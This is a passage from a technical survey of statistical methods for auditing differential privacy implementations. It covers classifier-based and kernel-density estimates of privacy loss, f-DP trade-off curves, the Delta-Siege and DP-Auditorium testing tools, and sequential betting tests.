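The classifier classifies each output as coming from D or D′, which are chosen with equal probability. An output from D reaches the classifier with probability e^−ε and is otherwise replaced with a blank. Blanks come only from D, so the classifier can make mistakes only on real outputs. StatDP uses the same thinning to remove the factor e^ε.

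The *Bayes-optimal classifier* is the one with the lowest possible error rate, R. For each output z, it chooses the more likely dataset, so its chance of error is half the smaller of q(z) and e^−ε·p(z). Adding these up gives

R = ½ · Σ min(q(z), e^−ε·p(z)) = ½ · e^−ε · (1 − Σ max(0, p(z) − e^ε·q(z))).

The last sum is the smallest δ that satisfies the privacy inequality in this direction, so

δ = 1 − 2·e^ε·R.

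For the broken noisy count at the claimed ε of 0.5, the best rule is to guess D′ whenever the output is above 1.375. This rule is wrong 14.3 per cent of the time, which gives a δ of 0.53. The version that reports only whether the output is below 1 has a δ of 0.39, so the full number reveals more.

A real classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the best possible one, so apart from sampling error, the δ it estimates can only be too low. To approach the true value, Lu and colleagues use the *k-nearest-neighbour* method, which classifies an output by a majority vote among the most similar training outputs. Its error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the sample grows, but at a speed that depends on the mechanism, and nobody can name a sample size that is enough for all mechanisms. Their guarantee also weakens quickly for outputs with many numbers. In their experiments, the method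 closely matched the known values of δ for Laplace and Gaussian noise and identified faulty versions of the sparse vector technique, the histogram and noisy max.

The formula multiplies any error in R by 2·e^ε, which is 3.3 at ε = 0.5 and almost 300 at ε = 5. Lu and colleagues say that 2^26 (67 million) samples are enough to estimate δ to within 10^−5 in about ten minutes. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary sampling error, because 67 million test outputs would leave a typical error of about 1.4 × 10^−4 in δ for the broken noisy count. Lu and colleagues concede that even a modern supercomputer cannot estimate values of δ below about 10^−7.

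All of this applies to one pair of datasets. Lu and colleagues proved that, if the inputs are unrestricted, no efficient black-box method can estimate δ to within any tolerance below 1/2 and be right noticeably more than half the time. For example, suppose a dataset consists of 100 yes-or-no entries. One mechanism always outputs 0, so its δ is 0. Another outputs 0 on every dataset except a secret one, where it outputs 1, so its δ is 1. An auditor who tries a billion of the 2^100 possible datasets has a chance of less than one in 10^21 of finding the secret one, and otherwise sees no difference between the mechanisms.

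*Relative differential privacy* requires the inequality to hold only for a chosen set T of datasets and the neighbours obtained by removing one record from each. A hospital's dataset of 1,000 patients has 1,000 such neighbours, so testing them all is possible, though at ten minutes each it would take about a week. The definition excludes neighbours with an added record because there could be an enormous number of them. If T contains every possible dataset, the definition is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy.

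Lu and colleagues designed this for research on a few fixed datasets, as is common in medicine. When a hospital adds a patient, the old result doesn't cover the new dataset until someone tests it too. The guarantee for the enlarged set of datasets then takes the larger ε and the larger δ from the two results.

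## Density estimates and tests of the whole trade-off curve

StatDP, DP-Finder and DP-Sniper all search for an event whose frequency differs between two datasets. Askin, Kutta and Dette argue in *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* that choosing the event is the harder part of an audit. A mechanism with 20 possible outputs has 2^20 events, about a million, and one with continuous outputs has infinitely many. Their method compares the two output distributions at single outputs instead of searching for an event.

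### Privacy loss at a single output

Let p and q be the densities of a mechanism's output on D and D′. If both are continuous, the smallest pure ε that holds for this pair is the largest value of

|ln p(t) − ln q(t)|

over all outputs t. No event can show a larger loss, because the ratio of an event's two probabilities is a weighted average of the density ratios at its points. A tiny interval around the most revealing output comes as close to the maximum as desired. For mechanisms with discrete outputs, the same formula holds with probabilities in place of densities.

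In the noisy count, with true counts of 1 and 2 and noise of scale b, the loss is 1/b at every output below 1 or above 2, and smaller in between, so almost any output shows the true ε. With Gaussian noise, which follows the normal distribution, the loss keeps growing as the outputs get more extreme, so the Gaussian mechanism does not satisfy pure ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

### Kernel density estimates

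A continuous mechanism practically never produces the same output twice, so an auditor cannot estimate p(t) by counting how often t occurs. A *kernel density estimate* uses the outputs near t instead. For n outputs X₁, …, Xₙ, it is

p̂(t) = (1/(n·h)) · Σ K((t − Xᵢ)/h).

The kernel K is usually the standard bell curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. The formula centers a bell curve on each output and averages the curves. The result resembles a smoothed histogram. A wide bandwidth blurs the estimated density, while a narrow one leaves it jagged because few outputs contribute at each point.

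Blurring does little harm if the density changes gradually. The guarantees therefore require *Hölder continuity*, meaning that for some constant C and some β between 0 and 1,

|p(t) − p(s)| ≤ C · |t − s|^β

for all outputs t and s. Laplace and Gaussian noise satisfy this with β = 1. With a suitable bandwidth, the error in the estimated ε then shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3) when the output is a single number, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. For discrete outputs, where simple frequencies replace the kernels, it takes four times as many.

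The method takes logarithms of the estimated densities, so small errors matter most where the density is low. If the true density is 0.2, an error of 0.001 changes its logarithm by 0.005. If the true density is 0.001, the same error can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Askin, Kutta and Dette therefore raise every estimate below a floor, such as 0.001, to that floor, and search only a bounded region of outputs. These limits don't affect the result for Laplace noise, because the loss reaches its maximum close to the true answers. But an auditor using them would miss a violation that occurs only among very rare outputs.

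### From estimated densities to a lower bound

The full procedure has three steps:

1. For each candidate pair of datasets, the auditor runs the mechanism n times on both, estimates the two densities, and finds the output where their logarithms differ most.
2. The auditor keeps the pair and the output with the largest estimated loss.
3. The auditor runs the mechanism N more times on each dataset of that pair, re-estimates both densities at that one output, and subtracts a margin for sampling error.

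The last step uses a narrower bandwidth, because the margin covers random error but not blur. With a bell-curve kernel and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is

1.645 · √(0.282 · (1/p + 1/q) / (N·h)).

For the correct noisy count (ε = 0.5), the densities at an output of 0 are 0.152 and 0.092. With 50,000 runs on each dataset and a bandwidth of 0.2, the margin is 0.037 and a typical lower bound is 0.46. Counting the event "output below 1" in the same runs would give a margin of only 0.013, because that event uses half of the outputs on D rather than only those near 0. When many outputs are equally revealing, counting a good event is more efficient, but the auditor has to find that event.

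Askin, Kutta and Dette tested eight mechanisms with claimed ε values of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. They used ten candidate pairs per audit and repeated each audit 1,000 times.

| Mechanisms | Runs per dataset in the search | Runs per dataset in the final step | Total runs per audit | Seconds on a desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, exponential, two versions of noisy max | 20,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 5 to 11 |
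| Four versions of the sparse vector technique | 100,000 | 500,000 | 3 million | 24 to 57 |

By their count, DP-Sniper's full search would have used about a billion runs. For the six mechanisms that satisfied their claims, the lower bound stayed below the true ε in about the intended 95 per cent of audits, or slightly more. Most bounds were close to the true value. The audits almost always refuted the privacy claims for Stoddard and colleagues' version of the sparse vector technique, and for Chen and colleagues' version when the claimed ε was 0.7 or 1.5. At a claimed ε of 0.2, they sometimes missed the violation in Chen and colleagues' version. The method does not cover Roth's version because its outputs mix words and numbers.

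The same tools can measure the privacy of one particular dataset. In one experiment, all six counts given to noisy max were 0 and the claimed ε was 1.5. The auditors tried every possible neighbour and found a privacy loss of about half the claimed value. The loss was smaller because counts of 0 can only rise, so the difference between any two counts can change by at most 1, whereas the general guarantee allows for one count rising while another falls.

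### Assumptions on both sides

Askin, Kutta and Dette criticize the two tools from 2018 for needing more than black-box access. They also object that DP-Sniper is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal event only if its classifier, a simple parametric model, can represent the ideal classifier. An auditor who knows nothing about the mechanism has no reason to assume that it can.

Density estimates also assume smoothness, which an auditor cannot confirm from outputs alone. This assumption matters for real software. The floating-point fault that DP-Sniper detected is in the last digits of the outputs. A kernel averages over a far wider range, so a density estimate would show ordinary Laplace noise.

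The confidence level is also approximate. It approaches 95 per cent as the number of runs grows, while Clopper–Pearson limits hold for any number of runs. Gorla and colleagues object that the theory gives neither the number of runs needed for a desired precision nor a guarantee for the choice of candidate pairs. Their histogram method provides both, under stricter smoothness conditions.

Kernel estimates get worse quickly as outputs grow longer. For an output of d numbers and β = 1, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)), so halving it takes 2^(2+d) times as many runs, which is 8 times for a single number and 4,096 times for ten. The experiments did not test this, since only three of the eight mechanisms had continuous outputs and each released a single number. Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, also consider kernel estimates better suited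 to low-dimensional outputs. *Auditing Differential Privacy in High Dimensions with the Kernel Quantum Rényi Divergence* (2022) proposes a kernel-based measure that avoids this problem. The measure defines a relaxed form of differential privacy and also yields tests of the pure and approximate forms.

### The trade-off function

The largest log ratio is a poor summary of Gaussian noise because it is infinite, even though the outputs that make it large almost never occur. Dong, Roth and Su proposed a fuller description, *f-differential privacy*, in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019).

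The trade-off curve builds on the guessing game, in which someone sees one output and guesses whether it came from D or D′. Let α be the false-alarm rate, the probability of guessing D′ when the output came from D. Let β be the miss rate, the probability of guessing D when it came from D′. The *trade-off function* T(α) is the smallest miss rate that any guessing rule can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most α. A mechanism is f-differentially private if T(α) ≥ f(α) for every α and every neighbouring pair, so a higher curve means stronger privacy. The highest possible curve is 1 − α, the best that someone can do without looking at the output.

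The ordinary definition of privacy translates directly into such a curve. Take the event "the rule guesses D′", which has probability α on D and 1 − β on D′. An (ε, δ) guarantee requires 1 − β ≤ e^ε·α + δ. The event "the rule guesses D" gives 1 − α ≤ e^ε·β + δ. Solving both for β gives

f(α) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)).

For pure privacy, δ is zero and the curve consists of two straight lines that meet where both error rates equal 1/(1 + e^ε). The broken noisy count has a true ε of 2, so the lines meet at 11.9 per cent. The best actual rule with equal error rates, "guess D′ if the output is above 1.5", is wrong more often, 18.4 per cent of the time. This ε is exact for the mechanism, but it describes the most revealing outputs and overstates what an attacker learns from the rest.

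A single (ε, δ) pair is just as incomplete. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to a count gives the curve

T(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. At ε = 1, the smallest valid δ for this mechanism is 0.127.

| False-alarm rate | Smallest miss rate allowed by ε = 1, δ = 0.127 | Actual smallest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.846 | 0.908 |
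| 0.05 | 0.737 | 0.740 |
| 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.317 |
| 0.50 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

The two curves touch only at false-alarm rates of 0.067 and 0.69. The gap between them matters because very different mechanisms can satisfy the same (ε, δ) pair. For example, a mechanism that publishes the raw data in 12.7 per cent of its runs, and satisfies pure privacy with ε = 1 in the others, also satisfies this pair. An auditor who tested only that pair could not tell this mechanism from Gaussian noise.

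Each (ε, δ) pair contributes two straight lines that support the true curve from below, as *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) illustrates. A list of the smallest δ for every ε carries the same information as the whole curve, according to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025). For Gaussian noise, a single number μ, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation, specifies the curve and replaces the 1 subtracted in the formula above.

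### Estimating the whole curve

Most earlier audits of f-differential privacy dealt with one training algorithm and assumed a particular family of trade-off curves. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (Askin, Dette and colleagues, 2025) estimates the curve for a fixed pair of datasets without assuming a family.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rules guess D′ whenever q(t)/p(t) exceeds a threshold η, and toss a biased coin when the ratio equals η. Ties matter for Laplace noise because the ratio is constant over large ranges of outputs, but estimated densities almost never reproduce them exactly. Askin and colleagues therefore replace the coin toss with a small random number added to the threshold, between −0.05 and 0.05 in their experiments. Where the ratio is nearly constant, this has the same effect as the coin toss.

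They estimate both densities with kernels and use them to calculate the two error rates at each of 1,000 thresholds between 0 and 15. The largest error anywhere on the estimated curve tends to zero as the number of runs grows, provided the random perturbation shrinks slowly enough. Errors in the estimated density ratio matter less here than when estimating a pure ε, because a rare output contributes little to either error rate even if its ratio is badly wrong. The method therefore needs no floor.

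The experiments used datasets of ten numbers, all 0 in D and with a single 1 in D′. They tested four mechanisms: Laplace noise, Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise on a random half of the records, and DP-SGD. DP-SGD, the standard method for training machine-learning models privately, limits each example's influence on a training step and adds noise to the step. The version tested here fits a single number in ten steps, so its exact curve is known, but the result provides little evidence about neural networks.

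With 1,000 runs on each dataset, even the worst estimates across 1,000 repetitions were fairly close to the true curve. With 100,000 runs, the error was almost too small to plot. Calculating a whole curve from 100,000 runs took 26 to 61 seconds on a personal computer.

### How the auditor decides

An estimated curve below the claimed one is not yet proof of a violation, since the estimate has some error. To test a claim, Askin and colleagues proceed as follows:

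1. They estimate the curve from 10,000 runs and find the threshold where it lies furthest below the claimed curve.
2. They train a k-nearest-neighbour classifier to apply that threshold. Extending the method of Lu and colleagues, they replace some outputs from one dataset with blanks, so that the best guess changes at the chosen ratio.
3. They measure the classifier's false-alarm and miss rates and draw a square around this point.
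4. They report a violation only if the whole square lies below the claimed curve.

The square extends in each direction by

w = √(ln(4/γ)/(2n)) + 12·√(2c²·ln(4/γ)/n),

where n is the number of runs, γ is the permitted probability of wrongly reporting a violation, and c depends on the length of the output. For single numbers, c is at most 3.86. The first term covers sampling error. The second covers the difference between the trained classifier and the best possible one, and at c = 3.86 it is 93 times as large.

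In one test, the noise had μ = 1 but the claim was μ = 0.5. The gap between the true and claimed curves is widest at a false-alarm rate of 0.227, where the true miss rate is 0.401 and the claimed one is 0.599. With a million runs and γ = 0.05, w is 0.139, so the square's upper right corner is at (0.365, 0.540). The claimed curve is at 0.438 there, below the corner, so the auditor reports nothing. With ten million runs, w is 0.044 and the corner moves to (0.270, 0.445). This is below the claimed value of 0.544, so the auditor reports a violation.

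The experiments gave the same result, and the violation appeared at ten million runs. For DP-SGD, the false claim was that training took five steps when it took ten. The two curves are about half as far apart there, and the auditor needed 100 million runs. The auditor reported no violation when the claims were true. Askin and colleagues advertise running times of one to two minutes, but these are for a million runs, which were too few to expose either false claim.

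The guarantees are again asymptotic, and the guarantee of eventually detecting a violation holds only for strictly convex curves, which excludes Laplace noise because its curve has straight sections. Shi and Ma construct a confidence band for the whole trade-off function that is valid for any number of runs, provided that the density ratio only rises or only falls as the output grows.

Most of the ten million runs are needed because of the large second term, which ensures that the square contains the error rates of the best possible rule. A refutation does not need this guarantee. The error rates of *any* rule lie on or above the true curve, so one rule that does better than the claim allows is enough to refute it. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) therefore uses measured error rates as upper limits on the true curve. For example, suppose the true counts are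 0 and 1, and the auditor fixes the rule "guess D′ if the output is above 0.75" in advance and counts its errors. Then only the first term of w remains, and 1,000 runs on each dataset make it 0.047, nearly as small as ten million runs did before. Kutta and colleagues build their sequential test on the same principle. To make violations easier to detect, they also choose the threshold that leaves room for the largest square below the claimed curve, instead of the one with the largest vertical gap.

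## Delta-Siege and DP-Auditorium: testing privacy libraries

The tests described so far need between a thousand and a hundred million runs. That is practical for a function that adds noise to one number, but not for a product that reads a large database on every run. In 2018, Facebook agreed to let outside researchers study the links its users had shared, and the records of public sharing alone exceeded 50 terabytes a day. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) draws on that project to explain how to build privacy software that developers can test.

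### Building a system that can be tested

Kifer and colleagues divide a system into three layers:

- The data access layer is the only part that reads the raw data. It computes exact answers and a bound on their sensitivity.
- The privacy layer adds the noise and keeps track of the privacy budget.
- The post-processing layer rounds, combines or corrects the noisy answers. It never touches the raw data, so its errors cannot weaken the guarantee.

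Only the privacy layer needs statistical tests. A developer can run this layer millions of times on tiny made-up inputs, such as an empty table and a table with one record, without waiting for the database.

Sensitivity bounds involve no randomness, so ordinary software tests can check them. Suppose a query doubles a salary table five times by appending it to itself, so every employee appears 32 times. If the system caps salaries at $300,000, one person can change the total by $9.6 million, and the noise must be scaled to that amount. A test can add one employee, count the extra rows, and compare the result with the system's own bound.

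Post-processing can hide a bug from a black-box test. Suppose the broken mechanism with noise of scale 0.5 releases the change in the number of patients since last year, which is −3 on D and −2 on D′. The event "output above −2" has probability 0.068 on D and 0.5 on D′, so a thousand runs on each dataset expose the fault. If a later step replaces negative outputs with 0, the best remaining event is "output above 0", which has probability 0.0012 on D and 0.0092 on D′. The true ε is still 2, but in a thousand runs on each dataset the event now occurs about once on D and nine times on D′, too few for the Clopper–Pearson limits to give a positive lower bound on ε. An auditor who tests the noise step alone avoids this problem.

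Testing the layers separately can miss a fault in what one layer passes to the next. Casacuberta and colleagues found that every library they examined that offers a private bounded sum scaled its noise to the ideal sensitivity instead of the larger one that rounding produces. If the noise generator in such a library is correct for the sensitivity it receives, a test of the privacy layer alone would miss the error.

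Kifer and colleagues want developers to automate these tests and repeat them regularly, since any update can introduce a new bug. They still base confidence in a system on mathematical proof and code review, because tests can reveal privacy violations but cannot rule them out. Proofs can also reveal violations, as when *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) formally showed that a Laplace mechanism in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic is not ε-differentially private.

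### Delta-Siege: many settings, one algorithm

Most privacy libraries let the user choose ε and δ, then calculate how much noise to add. A small δ makes the resulting privacy claim hard to test, because violations can be too rare to detect.

Delta-Siege, a tool from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, gets around this by testing other settings that lead to the same algorithm. *Group and Attack* (2023), which introduced the tool, points out that earlier auditing methods limited the violations they could find efficiently by fixing either ε or δ during the search.

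The Gaussian mechanism is a good example. The classical formula, which *DPpack* (2023) gives in its description of a privacy package for the R language, applies when ε is below 1. At sensitivity 1, it sets the standard deviation of the noise to

σ = √(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5, the square root is 4.84 and σ is 9.69. For ε = 0.3207 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 3.11 and σ is almost exactly the same, so the library runs the same program for both settings. An auditor testing the program at (0.5, 10^−5) can therefore look for a violation at (0.3207, 0.01) instead, where the relevant events may be far more common.

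A violation at (0.32, 0.01) breaks the library's guarantee for anyone who chooses that setting. It also shows that the program does not implement the Gaussian mechanism in the proof, since the proof covers both settings. However, it does not refute the claim at (0.5, 10^−5), because a mechanism that satisfies that claim can have a δ as high as 0.10 at ε = 0.32.

The setting with the largest δ is not always the easiest to refute, because the classical formula adds more noise than necessary. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes an exact alternative by Balle and Wang, which holds for every ε above zero. For (0.5, 10^−5), the exact method needs a standard deviation of only about 7.0. A fault in a library that uses the classical formula has to use up this surplus before it violates anything. Suppose a bug halves the noise from 9.69 to 4.84:

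| Setting with the same noise | δ that the claim allows | True δ with half the noise | Claim violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | Yes |
| ε = 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.0028 | Yes |
| ε = 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.006 | No |

An auditor who tested only ε = 0.32 would miss this bug, so it pays to search the whole group of settings.

The gain is much larger when the library uses the exact method, which adds the same noise for (0.5, 10^−5) as for (0.1, 0.021). Suppose a bug makes that noise 10 per cent too small. At ε = 0.5, the true δ rises from 0.00001 to 0.00004, and an auditor needs roughly 17 million runs on each dataset before the excess is three times the sampling error. At ε = 0.1, the true δ rises from 0.021 to 0.027, and about 140,000 runs are enough.

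Grouping does not depend on how events are found, so it can be combined with existing searches. Delta-Siege exposed vulnerabilities in most of the privacy frameworks its developers tested, including several that were previously unknown. In head-to-head comparisons, it outperformed the best existing auditing tools in 84 per cent of cases. According to *Group and Attack*, developers can use the tool's output to trace a vulnerability to its precise root cause, which no other privacy tester offered at the time.

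### DP-Auditorium: separate parts for two problems

Google's DP-Auditorium is a Python library for testing any mechanism written as a function that takes a dataset and the number of outputs to return. *DP-Auditorium* (Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) splits the audit into two parts that can be replaced separately. A *dataset finder* proposes neighbouring datasets, and a *tester* checks the mechanism for privacy violations on them. Users can add their own finders and testers.

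A *divergence* is a number that expresses how much two distributions differ. Each definition of privacy limits some divergence between the distributions of outputs on D and D′. The testers compute a lower bound on that divergence from samples and report a violation if the bound is above the limit.

For approximate privacy, the relevant quantity is the *hockey-stick divergence*. This is the smallest δ that holds for the pair in one direction at a given ε, the same sum that Gilbert and McMillan's tester estimates from a histogram. It can also be written as the largest value of

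(average of g on D) − e^ε · (average of g on D′)

over all functions g with values between 0 and 1. Any single function gives a lower bound, so the tester can train a neural network to find a good one without dividing the outputs into bins.

In practice, the network learns to classify outputs. For every output from D, the training data contain on average e^ε outputs from D′. If a classifier is right with probability A on fresh outputs mixed in this proportion, then

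δ ≥ (1 + e^ε)·A − e^ε.

At ε = 0.5, 62.2 per cent of the outputs come from D′. Always guessing D′ is right that often, and the formula gives a bound of zero for that accuracy. For the broken noisy count, the best classifier is right 82.2 per cent of the time, which gives a δ of 0.53. Lu and colleagues' formula gives the same value, but their method uses blanks instead of changing the proportion of outputs from D′.

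The tester subtracts a margin for sampling error. With 500,000 fresh outputs and a false-alarm probability of one third, the margin is about 0.002 at ε = 0.01 and 0.004 at ε = 1. Kong and colleagues used this high probability in their experiments. Because it applies to each comparison separately, a single alarm in a search over many pairs would be weak evidence of a violation. However, none of their testers flagged a private mechanism.

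### Rényi divergence and maximum mean discrepancy

The *Rényi divergence* averages the density ratio instead of looking for its largest value. For densities p on D and q on D′, and an order α above 1, it is

R_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_q[(p/q)^α],

where E_q is the average over outputs from D′. A larger α gives more weight to the most revealing outputs. As α grows without limit, the divergence approaches the largest value of ln(p/q), which determines pure ε. *Rényi differential privacy* limits the divergence at a chosen α for every neighbouring pair. This suits Gaussian noise, whose pure ε is infinite. With sensitivity 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its Rényi divergence is simply α/2.

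This divergence also has a form that a neural network can maximize. For any bounded function h of the output,

R_α ≥ (α/(α − 1)) · ln E_p[e^((α−1)·h)] − ln E_q[e^(α·h)],

with equality when h is ln(p/q). The range of h affects the cost. At α = 1.5, with 500,000 outputs from each dataset, the margin for sampling error is 0.011 if h stays between −1 and 1, but 0.23 if it can go from −5 to 5.

Kong and colleagues test pure privacy using the fact that an ε-differentially private mechanism has a Rényi divergence of at most the smaller of ε and 2αε². At α = 1.5 and a claimed ε of 0.5, the limit is 0.5. The broken noisy count has a divergence of 1.44, so a test could easily catch it. But a Laplace mechanism with a true ε of 0.98, almost twice the claimed value, has a divergence just under 0.5 and would pass.

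The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is the largest difference between the averages of a function on the two sets of outputs, over a class of functions of limited size. A kernel k, which scores how similar two outputs are, defines the class. No training is necessary, because the best function has a known form:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′) − 2·k(X, Y) + k(Y, Y′)],

where X and X′ are independent outputs from D, and Y and Y′ from D′. If outputs from the same dataset resemble each other more than they resemble outputs from the other dataset, the result is positive. For kernels with k(x, x) of at most 1, Kong and colleagues prove that an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism has an MMD of at most

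e^ε − 1 + (1 + e^−ε)·δ.

This limit is useful only for small ε. With a kernel that is never negative, such as the bell curve, the MMD cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. The limit is higher than that once ε is above 0.88 (at ε = 1 it is at least 1.72), so no mechanism could fail the test, even one that published the raw data.

### Which planted bugs the testers caught

Kong and colleagues gave the testers eight faulty mechanisms, each with a pair of datasets known to reveal the fault. Four compute an average but use the exact number of records, which is private, either to scale the noise or to divide the sum. The other four are the faulty versions of the sparse vector technique.

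The table shows how many of ten tests found the violation with 500,000 samples. The first number in each cell is for a claimed ε of 0.01 and the second for a claimed ε of 1.

| Faulty mechanism | Histogram | Hockey-stick | Rényi | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, Laplace noise scaled to the exact number | 0 / 0 | 9 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Average, Laplace noise, sum divided by the exact number | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
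| Average, Gaussian noise scaled to the exact number | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Average, Gaussian noise, sum divided by the exact number | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Roth's sparse vector version | Not applicable | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Lee and Clifton's version | Not applicable | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Stoddard and colleagues' version | Not applicable | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
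| Chen and colleagues' version | Not applicable | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The Rényi and MMD testers found nothing at ε = 1, largely because of their limits. In the first row, for example, the noise for one record is twice as wide as for two. That difference in width alone gives a Rényi divergence of 0.69 at α = 1.5, which is far above the limit of 0.0003 for ε = 0.01 but below the limit of 1 for ε = 1. The same difference gives a δ of 0.09 at ε = 1, which the hockey-stick tester can easily measure.

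For the sparse vector technique, the hockey-stick tester succeeded only at the larger ε. In Stoddard and colleagues' version, the counterexample occurs when the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. With threshold noise of scale 2/ε, the probability of this is 0.197 at ε = 1 but only 0.0025 at ε = 0.01, which is hardly more than the margin for sampling error. The wider noise at the smaller ε therefore makes the bug hard to detect, even though the true ε is infinite in both cases.

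No tester caught Roth's version, which was also the hardest for StatDP. The histogram tester handles only single-number outputs, so it could not run on any sparse vector version. Kong and colleagues also tried DP-Sniper, but it never finished, so they could not compare the new testers with it.

More samples made little difference to most of these results. The hockey-stick tester caught the same three sparse vector faults with 50,000 samples as with 500,000. On the Laplace average that divides by the exact number, the Rényi tester's detections fell from ten at 50,000 samples to seven at 100,000 and five at 500,000. Sampling theory does not explain this decline, so the training of the function may be responsible.

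Kong and colleagues conclude that no tester is best for everything and recommend combining them. The hockey-stick tester never did worse than the histogram in this table, but the Rényi and MMD testers sometimes did.

### Finding the datasets

An auditor of new software does not know which datasets will reveal a fault. DP-Auditorium can try pairs of datasets at random, work through a grid, or guide the search with Vizier, Google's optimization software. Vizier uses earlier results to favour pairs that look promising or that differ from those already tried.

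Kong and colleagues allowed 50 pairs per search at a claimed ε of 0.01. For the Laplace average that divides by the exact count, the hockey-stick tester needed an average of 1.5 pairs with random search, 2.5 with guided search and 30 with grid search. For the Gaussian version, it needed 46 pairs with random search and 19 with guided search, and grid search never succeeded. The Rényi tester needed 1.2 pairs with random search for the Gaussian version, so the choice of tester mattered more than the choice of search.

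None of the finders exposed any of the sparse vector faults. At ε = 0.01, the testers almost always missed those faults even on pairs known to reveal them, so this experiment gives little evidence of how well the finders would do at ε = 1.

### From research tool to routine testing

Another experiment used a mistake that developers make when training models privately. Private training *clips* each example's gradient to a maximum length G and adds noise in proportion to G. To save memory, some developers average the gradients of a small group of examples and clip only the average. Changing one example can then move the clipped average from length G in one direction to length G in the opposite direction, a distance of 2G, so noise scaled to G is half what the guarantee requires.

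Kong and colleagues simulated this fault in a single-parameter model by multiplying the noise by a factor s. The Rényi tester caught the violation when s was 0.6 or lower, which includes the common error at 0.5, but it would have missed noise that was 30 per cent too small. *DP-Auditorium* (Ribero Díaz, 2024), Google's announcement of the open-source release, reports the same limit for the hockey-stick tester.

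The testers also caught two mistakes that Kong and colleagues had not planted. The researchers had believed that Lee and Clifton's version was private, and could not understand why the hockey-stick tester kept rejecting it until they reread Lyu and colleagues' analysis. They had also written an averaging mechanism that they thought was correct. It added noise to both the sum and the number of records but spent the full privacy budget on each, and the tester correctly flagged it.

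Kong and colleagues intend DP-Auditorium more as an integration test, which checks a larger part of the system and can take longer, than as a unit test, which developers run after every small change. Training the hockey-stick classifier was the slowest option on a CPU, but a GPU made it faster than most of the other testers at 500,000 samples.

Interest in such testing has spread beyond the groups that built the tools. OpenDP, a community that develops open-source privacy software, held a session on attacks and auditing at its 2023 meeting. In *Join the Privacy Attacks & Auditing Working Group!*, the community sought members for a group that would make attacks part of developing and testing real deployments.

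Routine use remains harder to achieve. According to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, a tool that finds bugs in real code and runs automatically alongside a project's other tests is still a goal. The blog explains that most differentially private software is a chain of steps that alternates ordinary calculations with noise from a trusted mechanism. A black-box test of the whole chain can reveal a violation without showing which step caused it.

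## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

Nearly all the audits described so far fix the number of runs in advance. The right number depends on how badly the mechanism violates its claimed privacy guarantee, which the auditor doesn't know. About 2,000 runs on each dataset are enough to expose the version of noisy max that releases the highest value, yet StatDP always uses 500,000 for its final test. For a subtler fault, 500,000 may be too few. According to Kutta and colleagues, sample sizes in privacy audits often exceed the theoretical minimum by two or three orders of magnitude.

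An auditor who computes a p-value after every few runs and stops once it drops below 0.05 gives a sound mechanism a new chance to fail at every look. Kutta and colleagues simulated this practice with normally distributed data whose true mean was 0, testing after each new value whether the mean differed from 0. Within 200 values, about 24 per cent of the simulations raised a false alarm, and the rate tends to 100 per cent if testing never ends. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) note in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that the statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. They also cite a survey in which 56 per cent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

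### Testing by betting

Ramdas and colleagues describe a kind of test that the auditor can check after every run. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the privacy claim before each run. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, each bet multiplies the capital by at most 1 on average. The capital can never fall below zero.

*Ville's inequality* states that, if the claim is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose α = 0.05 and the auditor stops when the capital reaches 20. The average final capital is still at most 1, because no stopping rule can turn unfavourable bets into favourable ones. The audits that reach 20 contribute at least 20 times their probability to this average, so their probability is at most 1/20. An auditor can therefore check the capital after every run and reject the claim once the capital reaches 20. The capital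 at any stopping point is an *e-value*, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* defines as a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

In the noisy count, the auditor can toss a fair coin before each run to choose between D, where the count is 1, and D′, where it is 2. Only outputs below 1 lead to a bet. Among these, the share that comes from D is p₁/(p₁ + p₂), and a claim of ε limits it to

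e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 62.2 per cent at ε = 0.5. For the broken mechanism, whose true ε is 2, the share is 88.1 per cent.

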